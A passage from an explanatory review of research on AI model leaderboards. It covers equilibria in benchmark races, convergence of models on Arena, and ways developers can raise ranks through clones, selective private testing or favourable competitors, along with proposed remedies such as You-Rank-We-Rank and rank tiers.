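- Effort has diminishing returns, and scores eventually level off.
- The extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

Under these assumptions, any pure equilibrium ranks the models by capability. Suppose a weaker model finished ahead of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer could catch up by spending no more than the weaker model's developer had spent to get ahead. If the higher place was worth that much to one developer, it would be worth that much to the other, so the stronger model's developer would overtake and the original ranking could not be an equilibrium.

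Nobody spends anything in such an equilibrium. The developer in last place can't fall any further, so it saves money by stopping. The developer above it then stays ahead without any effort, so it stops too, and the same reasoning continues to the top of the list. (This assumes that ties never favour the weaker model.)

The game has a pure equilibrium only if no developer would gain by overtaking the model directly above its own. For every model below the top, the cost of just overtaking the next model up must be at least as large as the difference in reward between the two places.

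For example, suppose first place is worth 10 more than second, each extra point costs 1, and the stronger model starts 3 points ahead. If neither developer spends anything, the weaker one can pay slightly more than 3 to gain 10. The stronger one could prevent this by spending 7, because overtaking it would then cost more than 10. But if the weaker developer gives up, the stronger one is wasting its 7, so it stops spending, and the weaker one can again gain by overtaking it. If the stronger model had started 12 points ahead, neither developer would have spent anything.

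Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, but their theorem applies only when some reward gap exceeds the cost of overtaking, and they don't measure what a place is worth to any developer. The theorem also rules out only pure equilibria, so there might still be an equilibrium in which developers randomize, as players do in an all-pay contest.

The race is most likely to be unstable when scores are close together, as on old benchmarks where every leading model does well and very hard ones where every model does badly. Stability also depends on how rewards vary by rank. If the same prize of 10 fell in equal steps across ten places, each step would be worth about 1.1, and a 3-point lead would be enough to deter a challenge.

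### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues' remedy is a protocol called tune-before-test, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt proposed in 2025. The designer gives every model the same amount of benchmark-specific training before scoring it. This uses up the easy improvements, so a developer that wants to overtake its neighbour has to make harder ones. Once the designer has tuned the models enough that overtaking is never worth the effort, there is a pure equilibrium in which no developer does any extra training and the ranking matches the models' capability. This equilibrium remains if the designer tunes the models further.

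Chen and colleagues tested how much difference tuning makes by training five versions of Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used model size as a stand-in for capability and fitted a curve to each model's progress. Without tuning, 18 extra training steps would be enough to change the models' order. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, changing the order would take at least 384,668 more. That figure is an extrapolation, since it is more than 100 times the amount of training in the experiment.

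Much less tuning might be enough. Using a rough approximation, Chen and colleagues estimate that about 4 steps of tuning would deter overtaking if moving up one place were worth 1,000 steps of effort.

The results on eight other benchmarks mostly fit the assumptions. On some, such as HellaSwag, a smaller model could never catch up with a larger one, so there was no challenge to deter. Chen and colleagues expect real competitors to be closer in capability than five sizes of one model.

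Tune-before-test requires the designer to pay for training every model, which is difficult to do at all if a company offers its model only through a closed service. The protocol also partly measures how well a model adapts to new training, which may not be what users care about. The guarantee about the final order also assumes that effort costs every developer about the same. If the weaker model's developer could raise its score at a much lower cost, it might take the higher place and keep it.

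### Scoring developers by win rate

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers that care about win rate instead of rank and invest in several categories, such as coding and writing. With N developers, developer i's payoff is

u_i = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_j Σ_k w_k · σ(F_i(x_i)_k − F_j(x_j)_k) − c(Σ_k x_i,k).

Here j indexes the rivals and k indexes the categories. Developer i invests x_i,k in category k, and its production function F_i turns its investments into capabilities. The function σ turns a lead in capability into a probability of winning a comparison, as the Bradley-Terry formula does. The weight w_k is category k's share of the comparisons, and c is the cost of the total investment.

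A pure equilibrium exists if returns diminish fast enough. With two developers, one category and a production function f, it is sufficient that costs don't rise more slowly as investment grows and that

σ″(z)/σ′(z) < −f″(x)/f′(x)²

by some margin for every lead z and investment x. The left side measures how sharply the win-probability curve bends upward, and the right side measures how quickly returns diminish. The general theorem applies a similar condition to each category and also allows the two sides to be equal at the limit.

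Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the left side is always below 1 but can come arbitrarily close to it. If f(x) = a·ln(1 + x), the right side is 1/a, so an equilibrium is certain to exist when a is at most 1. When a is exactly 1, a developer that invests x against a rival's y wins with probability

(1 + x)/(2 + x + y).

This is a Tullock contest in which each player starts with one free unit of effort. If each additional unit costs 0.1, each developer buys 1.5 of them in equilibrium. Each wins half the time and has a payoff of 0.35, compared with 0.5 if neither had invested.

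Now suppose that returns don't diminish, so f(x) = x, while everything else stays the same. There is no longer a pure equilibrium:

- If both developers invest equally, either gains by investing slightly more, because its chance of winning rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit and each unit costs only 0.1.
- If one invests less than the other, it does better either to invest nothing or to leap ahead, because each extra unit helps more than the last until it catches up.
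- If it invests nothing, the leader's best investment is about 2.06, which wins 89% of comparisons. The trailing developer then gets 0.11 by staying out, but 0.47 by investing twice as much as the leader.

Raman and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with these linear returns whenever the win-probability curve is steep enough relative to the cost of investment.

### Why the two models disagree

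Both models include costly effort and diminishing returns. They differ mainly in how much a small lead matters. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a developer who moves 0.01 ahead of an equal rival raises its win rate by about 0.25 percentage points. In the benchmark game, the same lead earns the entire reward for the higher place.

Making the win-probability curve steeper brings one model close to the other. If we multiply every lead by τ before applying the Bradley-Terry formula, the logarithmic production function satisfies the existence condition only when a is at most 1/τ. As τ grows, the curve approaches a jump from losing to winning, and no fixed amount of diminishing returns is enough to keep satisfying the condition. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that using win rate instead of rank simplifies the game and affects whether an equilibrium exists.

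The equilibria also differ. In any pure equilibrium of the benchmark game, every developer stops spending. Developers scored by win rate can keep investing at equilibrium, because each extra unit of investment still brings a small gain.

Real leaderboards have features of both models. Noisy votes and customers who ignore small differences make rewards smoother, while headlines about first place make them more abrupt. Arena's single rating also isn't quite the same as the win rate in Raman and colleagues' formula. Suppose an AI model leads its rival by 4 in one category and trails by 1 in another of equal weight. It wins 98% of comparisons in the first category and 27% in the second, for an average of 63%. Averaging the leads before applying the formula would give 82%.

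### When the designer wants a weaker race

Noise can also smooth a prize that depends only on who finishes first. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, use this idea to study how much each question in a benchmark should count. They begin with a single lab that dislikes risk. If the benchmark has one question, its best weight is

v = xw/(x + rs),

where w is the social value of doing better on the question, x is how readily effort improves the result, s is the variance of the noise and r is the lab's aversion to risk. A noisier question gets less weight because the risk it creates is a cost to the lab. With many questions, the formula becomes

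v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw,

where the matrix M describes how effort improves the questions together and Σ describes their noise.

Haupt and colleagues then model two identical labs competing for the higher score. These labs are risk-neutral, but a formula of the same form holds, with w halved and a new coefficient in place of r. The value w is halved because both labs put in effort but only the winner's model is used.

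The new coefficient arises because the designer can't strengthen the incentive to work by scaling up the question weights. In a race, doubling every weight leaves the winner unchanged, so the strength of the incentive depends largely on the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. The coefficient is the shadow price of this constraint, meaning how much the designer would gain if the constraint loosened slightly. It is positive when the prize gap gives the labs too little incentive and negative when it gives them too much.

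In this example, two questions are equally valuable and equally easy to improve (w and x are both 1), and their noise is independent, with variances of 1 and 2. The table shows the results of Haupt and colleagues' formula for three prize gaps.

| Gap between prizes | Coefficient | Weight on the precise question relative to the noisy one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3.07 | 0 | 1 |
| 5.54 | −0.25 | 0.67 |

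The designer favours the precise question when the gap is small, because it makes effort more likely to decide the race, and the noisy one when the gap is large, because more luck discourages excessive effort. A negative coefficient therefore doesn't mean the labs enjoy risk. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, the firm could have made the prizes more equal instead, but a leaderboard's designer usually can't.

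As in other contests, the race has a pure equilibrium only if there is enough noise relative to the prize gap.

### Specialists and generalists

Even if a race reaches an equilibrium, developers may invest in different things. Raman and colleagues give an example with two developers and two equally weighted categories, which we can call coding and writing. An investment of x gives developer 1 a capability of ln(1 + x) in coding but a quarter as much in writing. Developer 2 has the opposite strengths. Each unit of investment costs 1/18.

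In equilibrium, developer 1 invests one unit in coding and nothing in writing, and developer 2 does the reverse. Each developer wins two thirds of comparisons in its strong category and one third in the other. A little more investment in coding would raise developer 1's win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost per unit, while investment in writing would raise it half as fast. This remains an equilibrium as long as each developer is at most half as productive in its weak category as in its strong one.

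If both developers were fully productive in both categories, there would be an equilibrium in which each developer invested 1.25 units in each category. Their models would be identical. Each developer would still win half of all comparisons but would invest 2.5 times as much as a specialist.

Raman and colleagues prove more general versions of both results. Developers with nearly the same production functions end up with nearly the same strengths if the equilibrium is stable enough. Under further conditions, lasting differences in the cost of improving each skill keep developers' capabilities apart. Different methods can still produce similar models. In another example, one developer invests only in its first activity and the other only in its second, but both end up with almost all their capability in the same category.

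*Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) finds a stronger tendency towards similar models. In its setting, users can choose a different model for each task but sometimes choose badly. A new developer has a fixed number of points to divide among the tasks. Suppose there are two tasks, an existing model offers a value of 5 on each, and users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

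| New model's points | How it divides them | Its average win rate | Average value to users per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no new model) | – | – | 5 |
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 27% | 4.7 |
| 8 | 8 and 0 | 48% | 6.4 |
| 12 | 6 and 6 | 73% | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12 and 0 | 50% | 8.5 |

If a developer has 8 points to divide among tasks, specializing is better than an even split for both the developer and users. With 12 points, the developer wins more often by being slightly better at everything, although users would gain much more from a specialist. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a sufficiently strong entrant always maximizes its overall win rate by winning equally often on every task. Once a model wins nearly every comparison on one task, further improvement there barely raises its win rate, but users still benefit from better answers.

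Existing developers have a similar incentive. If two developers can each make a small improvement, each raises its win rate most by improving on the task where they are most evenly matched. This task is the same for both, so they both improve on it, although users would prefer them to improve on different tasks.

This is consistent with the example of coding and writing. Donahue and Raghavan assume that gaining a point takes the same investment on every task, so nothing offsets the incentive to focus on close contests. In Raman and colleagues' example, the two categories are equally close, with one developer ahead by two wins to one in each, so the difference in productivity decides where each developer invests.

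*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) finds that platforms choosing among available models can also end up with similar offerings. In one example, two platforms replace more varied models with a new one that is good for most users. Total user welfare falls because users with less common needs are served less well.

### Rewarding value as well as wins

Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's probability of winning by the value of its answer. Under this measure, with 12 points, the new developer would score 8.8 by dividing them evenly and 12.0 by specializing, so its incentive would match the users' interest. Leaderboard operators could estimate value by asking users to rate the answer they choose, though voting would then be somewhat harder than just picking between two answers.

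The weighted rule can still reward changes that hurt users. Suppose one model gives answers worth 5 and another gives answers worth 1. Users seldom choose the weaker model, and get 4.93 on average. If the weaker model improves to 4, users mistakenly choose it more often, and their average falls to 4.73. Its developer gains under either rule. Donahue and Raghavan show that when two developers make small improvements, the weighted rule can be worse for users than the ordinary win rate only if one developer would harm users by improving on either task.

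They also applied their formulas to MT-Bench-101, a set of 13 conversational tasks, each scored up to 10. They gave a hypothetical new model 120 points to divide among the tasks in competition with the three weakest models in their data. Its win rate was highest when its scores ranged from about 6 to 10. Scoring 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the other maximized the weighted rate and left users better off overall. The scores came from real models, but the developers' choices were calculated, so this doesn't show that companies would respond the same way.

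### What Arena's ratings show

Raman and colleagues looked for similar patterns in Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Their data covered 422 models from 59 organizations. They used eight categories that were available throughout that period, including coding, math and creative writing.

The top of the leaderboard became more crowded between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, so the crowding wasn't only due to leading companies releasing more models.

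Developers also tended to improve most where they were furthest behind. Raman and colleagues compared 106 new flagship models from 12 developers with the models they replaced. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its new model tended to improve by 4.8 points more in that category. This estimate accounts for each developer's usual progress in the category and for trends across the field.

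Noise in the votes can create part of such a pattern. If votes happen to underrate a company's old model, that model seems further behind and its replacement seems a bigger improvement. Correcting for this noise lowered the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480. In a separate check, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 votes at random and found that noise alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10.

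Some differences between developers persisted. After Raman and colleagues subtracted each developer's overall strength and each category's average, Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and math. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter.

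This is weaker evidence against sameness than it may seem, because subtracting category averages removes any change that all developers share. If every company had shifted its effort from writing to coding, these figures wouldn't show it. The remaining differences between developers' strengths also shrank in later periods, after growing at first.

Usage became more evenly spread among developers as the ratings converged. Raman and colleagues examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They measured the effective number of developers, which equals the actual number if all have equal shares and is lower if a few dominate. This number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the text processed. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, though, and software chooses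 the model for some of its customers.

### Why the pattern doesn't show that leaderboards caused it

Raman and colleagues say that their data don't establish that evaluation caused the convergence. Competition and model development changed together, and there is no comparison group of unranked developers. Companies could have become more alike because they used similar research, hired from one another or reached the point where further progress was harder. Their customers might also have demanded the same improvements without a leaderboard.

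One check by Raman and colleagues weakens the case for rivalry as the cause. A developer can be far behind because its own model is weak or because its rival is strong. When the researchers separated the two, a stronger rival did not predict a better new model (estimated effect −0.078, standard error 0.116). Developers seem to have been correcting their own weaknesses, which they would have reason to do even if they cared only about absolute scores.

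The correction for noisy votes also does not account for real variation between releases. If one model is unusually bad at math, its successor will probably be closer to the company's normal standard, even if the company isn't trying to catch up.

The gaps may also be shrinking because the leaderboard lists more models, which brings 10th place closer to the top even if the overall range of ability stays the same. If 100 models are spread evenly over 400 rating points, the 10th is about 36 points behind the leader. With 400 models over the same range, it is about 9 points behind. Ratings can also converge because voters' requests are too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

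A change in the leaderboard itself would provide better evidence. If Arena gave one category more weight and developers' models then improved faster in that category than in similar ones, the difference would be harder to explain without the leaderboard.

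## Raising a rank without improving the model

A model's place on a leaderboard depends partly on which other models are listed and on luck in the votes or test questions. A developer can therefore move up by choosing which models to enter, without even training them to score higher on the benchmark.

### Ratings depend on who else is listed

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and every pair gets the same number of votes, so all three have equal Bradley-Terry ratings. Someone then enters copies of C under other names. Each copy does as well as C against A and B, and wins half its comparisons with C. The table shows the new ratings on the chess scale, with C's rating set to 0.

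| Entries of C, including the original | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 43% | 57% | −35 | +35 |
| 10 | 34% | 66% | −109 | +109 |

When C is entered twice, B rises because it usually beats C, and A falls because it usually loses to C. The ratings then imply that B beats A 60% of the time, although A still wins 70% of their comparisons.

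*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that when every pair of models gets the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ratings rank models by their average win rates. A model that beats every rival can therefore miss first place. If A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time, B ranks first because its average win rate is 67.5% and A's is 55%.

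These results don't depend on luck, so collecting more votes wouldn't change them. They arise because these match-ups don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. If the formula were exactly right, adding copies of C wouldn't change the true ratings of A and B.

### A clone as an extra lottery ticket

Hays and colleagues show that even if the formula is exactly right, a developer can benefit from entering clones, which are identical or nearly identical copies of a model entered separately. In their setup, each developer decides how many copies of each of its models to enter and wants first place on one or more lists, such as all models, open-weight models or models below a certain price.

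A clone has two effects:

- **An extra lottery ticket.** Each copy gets its own votes, and so its own luck. The developer benefits from whichever copy does best.
- **A new competitor.** Every other model now has to face the clone as well, which shifts all the estimated ratings a little. This can help or hurt the developer, but the shift is small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

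Cloning helps when the first effect outweighs the second. Hays and colleagues prove that this happens, given enough models and enough votes per pair, if the developer cares about some list on which the model has a real chance of coming first and there is also a real chance that none of the developer's models will. Cloning doesn't help a model that has no chance of winning or is certain to win. With unlimited votes the better model would always win, so there would be no luck to exploit.

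Arena's leaderboard is still far from that point. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of comparisons. In 30 votes between two such models, the weaker one would win a majority about 14% of the time. A rating is steadier because it pools votes against every opponent, but many models are so close that chance could reorder them.

Hays and colleagues treated Arena's published ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true ratings and simulated new votes to estimate the gains. With one clone, some models rose by seven places or more. The gains were largest on specialized lists such as coding, where pairs averaged fewer than 30 votes, and much smaller on the main text list. Models in a tight cluster gained most, while the very best and very worst gained almost nothing.

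### When everyone enters clones

If n developers have equally good models and one of them enters k copies while the others enter one each, that developer comes first with probability k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers, a second copy raises its chance from 10% to 18%, and ten copies raise it to 53%.

This is the formula for a Tullock contest, with copies in place of effort. Suppose each entry costs 1% of what first place is worth. If nine developers enter one model each, the tenth does best by entering 21 copies, which gives it a 70% chance of winning. But if the others respond, in equilibrium each of the ten enters nine copies. Each then has the same 10% chance of winning as if all had entered one model, but together they spend 90% of the value of first place. If entries were free, every developer would enter as many copies as the rules allowed.

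Cloning also harms the leaderboard's users by making ratings less precise. If it raises the number of entries from ten to ninety, the number of pairs rises from 45 to 4,005, so the same number of votes gives each pair 1/89 as many. Each entry gets a ninth as many votes, which roughly triples the standard error of its rating. Rankings then depend more on luck, which increases the incentive to add another clone if the models differ in quality.

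### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require the platform to detect clones:

1. Each developer enters its models and ranks them from best to worst.
2. Users vote, and the platform estimates Bradley-Terry ratings as usual.
3. The platform lowers each model's rating to the lowest rating among that model and all those its developer ranked above it.
4. It orders all the models by these corrected ratings. If two models from one developer tie, the developer's own order decides.

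Suppose a developer enters two clones and ranks the first above the second. If the first clone's estimated rating is 1500 and the second's is 1520, the second drops to 1500. If the first's is 1520 and the second's is 1500, both stay as they are. Either way, the developer's best rating is the one its first clone earned. The developer has to rank the clones before seeing the votes, so it gains nothing by entering the second.

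Taking the lowest rating matters because a clone would still help if the ratings were averaged instead. A related scheme, which the machine-learning conference ICML tried for peer review, averages scores when they contradict an author's own ranking. Under that scheme, the developer would keep 1520 when its first clone was lucky and get 1510 when its second was.

The guarantee is approximate. A developer can gain at most a small amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, whatever the other developers enter and however anyone ranks their own models. The bound on this gain is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. The remaining gain comes from the new-competitor effect. In the simulations, clones brought almost no gain on average, though a few models still rose by about two places.

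A developer may have a reason to misreport its ranking of its own models. Suppose it has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one. Neither can come first overall, but the open one might lead the open-weight list, where its best rival has a rating of 1450. The votes give the closed model 1440 and the open one 1460. If the developer has honestly ranked the closed model higher, the open one drops to 1440 and falls behind its rival. Ranking the open model first would have kept it at 1460, at the top of the open-weight list.

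Hays and colleagues solve this by making the correction separately on each list, so that a closed model can't affect the open-weight ranking. A developer then does best by ranking its models honestly, however many votes there are, provided it enters each model once. The drawback is that two lists may put the same two models in opposite orders. Another version ignores the developer's ranking of two models once there are enough votes to separate them confidently, which also protects against honest mistakes.

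All of this assumes that developers enter their models at the same time. On a live leaderboard, a developer could enter a clone, see how it did, and then enter another and rank it above the first. The developer could repeat this until a clone did well by chance. The platform would need another rule to prevent that.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Private testing offers a similar advantage without filling the list with copies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined two million Arena comparisons and found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions and published only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the period before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

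The researchers also entered identical copies of a model and got different scores. Arena replied that the scores it was shown, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer still benefits from noise if it can choose the highest of several scores.

The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the effect. Arena rejected a simulated gain of more than 100 points because the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. Its own analysis estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched rivals, the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. An 11-point gain reflects a small difference in quality, raising a 50%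 win rate to less than 52%, but it is larger than the 7 points that separated the top two models in late November 2026.

Arena also argued that any developer could test several versions, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the advantage fades as new users vote. An advantage due to luck does fade. If 2,000 new votes join 3,000 earlier ones, a lucky gain of 11 points shrinks to about 7, and it keeps shrinking as more votes arrive. A version that is really better keeps its advantage, and finding such a version is a legitimate use of testing.

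*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test multiple versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. But Arena now marks a score that includes votes from before the release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. If Arena lists a model before its general release, the developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

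Arena has also changed how often models appear. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), Arena, then called LMArena, showed higher-scoring models more often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had argued that such differences gave large companies more data to learn from, and estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total. Arena now typically gives public models equal chances of appearing.

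### How far ranks can move

The cycle with copies of C suggests that a developer could gain by having the right rivals on the list. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they found the competitor whose presence helped it most and added ten copies of that competitor. Most models rose by one to seven places. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th.

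The models that moved furthest were usually just below a dense cluster, where a few more points can raise a model many places. Fleisig and colleagues also found that skewing the votes or the mix of requests could move some models by 15 to 20 places.

A ranking can shift like this without any manipulation. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places. Removing a family also removes many votes, so they compared this with removing the same number of votes at random. Random removal explained some but not all of the movement.

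These experiments used recorded votes rather than a live leaderboard. The number of changes needed to shift a model's rank grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes, so ranks on Arena's main text list, which has millions of votes, should be much harder to shift than those on its smaller lists.

First place can depend on very few votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that reversing 3 of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the leader. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes could do the same. Both results are worst cases, because the researchers looked for the most influential votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random instead, the overall order stayed almost the same.

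### The winner's curse

The leader's score tends to be too high even if nobody manipulates anything. If ten equally good models take the same test, the one that comes first had the best luck with the questions, and it would probably do worse on a new set. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent it.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck inflates the winner's score by re-ranking the models on random subsets of the questions. Their data included 173 entries for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random (allowing repeats), ranked the models on them, and compared the winner's score on those tasks with its score on all 500. They averaged the difference over 5,000 draws, then scaled it down to match the full test, because a smaller test involves more luck.

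The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, and the method estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025 were smaller than that. The correction reduced the leaders' advantage over the third model from 0.4 points to 0.1.

The overstatement is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. SWE-bench Verified would need 2,000 tasks to reduce the overstatement from 0.9 points to 0.45. This assumes that the new tasks resemble the old ones and that the same models compete.

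Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before correction and 0.73 after. The correction covers only luck in the choice of tasks, not a developer training on the test or publishing its best attempt. It may also overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

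### Tiers and rank intervals

One remedy is to stop reporting differences that the data can't support. Xu and colleagues use their repeated competitions to find the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, and group models whose ranges overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, ranges that cover 80% of the repeated rankings put 13 models in the leading tier, and each of the two leaders could plausibly be anywhere from first to sixth. A more cautious designer could use ranges that cover 99%, which put 29 models in the tier.

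Tiers reduce the reward for a tiny lead, so they weaken the motive to enter clones. They also let tied developers share the credit for first place, which can make an equilibrium strict. But a developer just below a tier's cutoff has as much reason to look for a few lucky points as a runner-up does now.

According to LMArena, Arena has given every model both a unique rank and a "rank spread" since November 2025. The spread runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is 1 plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own, and the worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. In late November 2026, the top two models' margins of error overlapped, so the runner-up's best possible rank was 1. Careful readers can see that the order is unsettled, but the top-ranked model's developer can still advertise it as number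 one.

Rankings are harder to manipulate convincingly when readers check the margins of error. Oyarhoseini and colleagues calculated how many votes someone would have to change to put one model above another with no overlap between their margins of error. On average, this took 13 times as many votes as swapping the models' places, but on several datasets it was still less than 5% of the votes.

### Other ways to combine votes

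A designer could also change how votes become a ranking. Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by models that already do well, to reduce the effect of adding weak competitors. The largest gain from favourable entries fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) presents ratings that always put a model first if it beats every other model head to head. In the earlier example where A beats both rivals 55% of the time, A would lead even if copies of C were added. When A, B and C beat one another in a cycle, no model beats all the others, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

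Any single ranking can also fail a large group of users. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 60% of users rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. Bradley-Terry ratings put a, b and c on top, the three models the minority likes least. The researchers instead require that, for every k, no more than about 1/k of users prefer some excluded model to all of the top k. In the example, 40% of users, which is more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three, so f has to move into the top three. A developer couldn't keep f out by filling those places with clones of a, because the same 40% would still prefer f.

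This approach requires the platform to ask each person for several comparisons. Haghtalab and colleagues describe another population with exactly the same pairwise results, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. If each person votes only once, the platform can't tell the two populations apart.

A ranking rule that resists one kind of gaming can be vulnerable to another. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. For the median model, it was 22 if the benchmark ranked models by average win rate and 13 if it used average score. But ranking by average win rate lets other entries change the order of two models, as copies of C did to A and B. Ranking by average score prevents this because each model's average depends only on its own results.

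Limiting entries would address cloning more directly, but a platform would have to decide what counts as a separate model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that two versions of Claude Opus 5, labelled "high" and "max", joined the text list on the same day in July 2026. Users may want to compare such versions, so a strict limit of one entry per model would remove useful information. You-Rank-We-Rank would allow both, as long as Anthropic said in advance which one it expected to do better.
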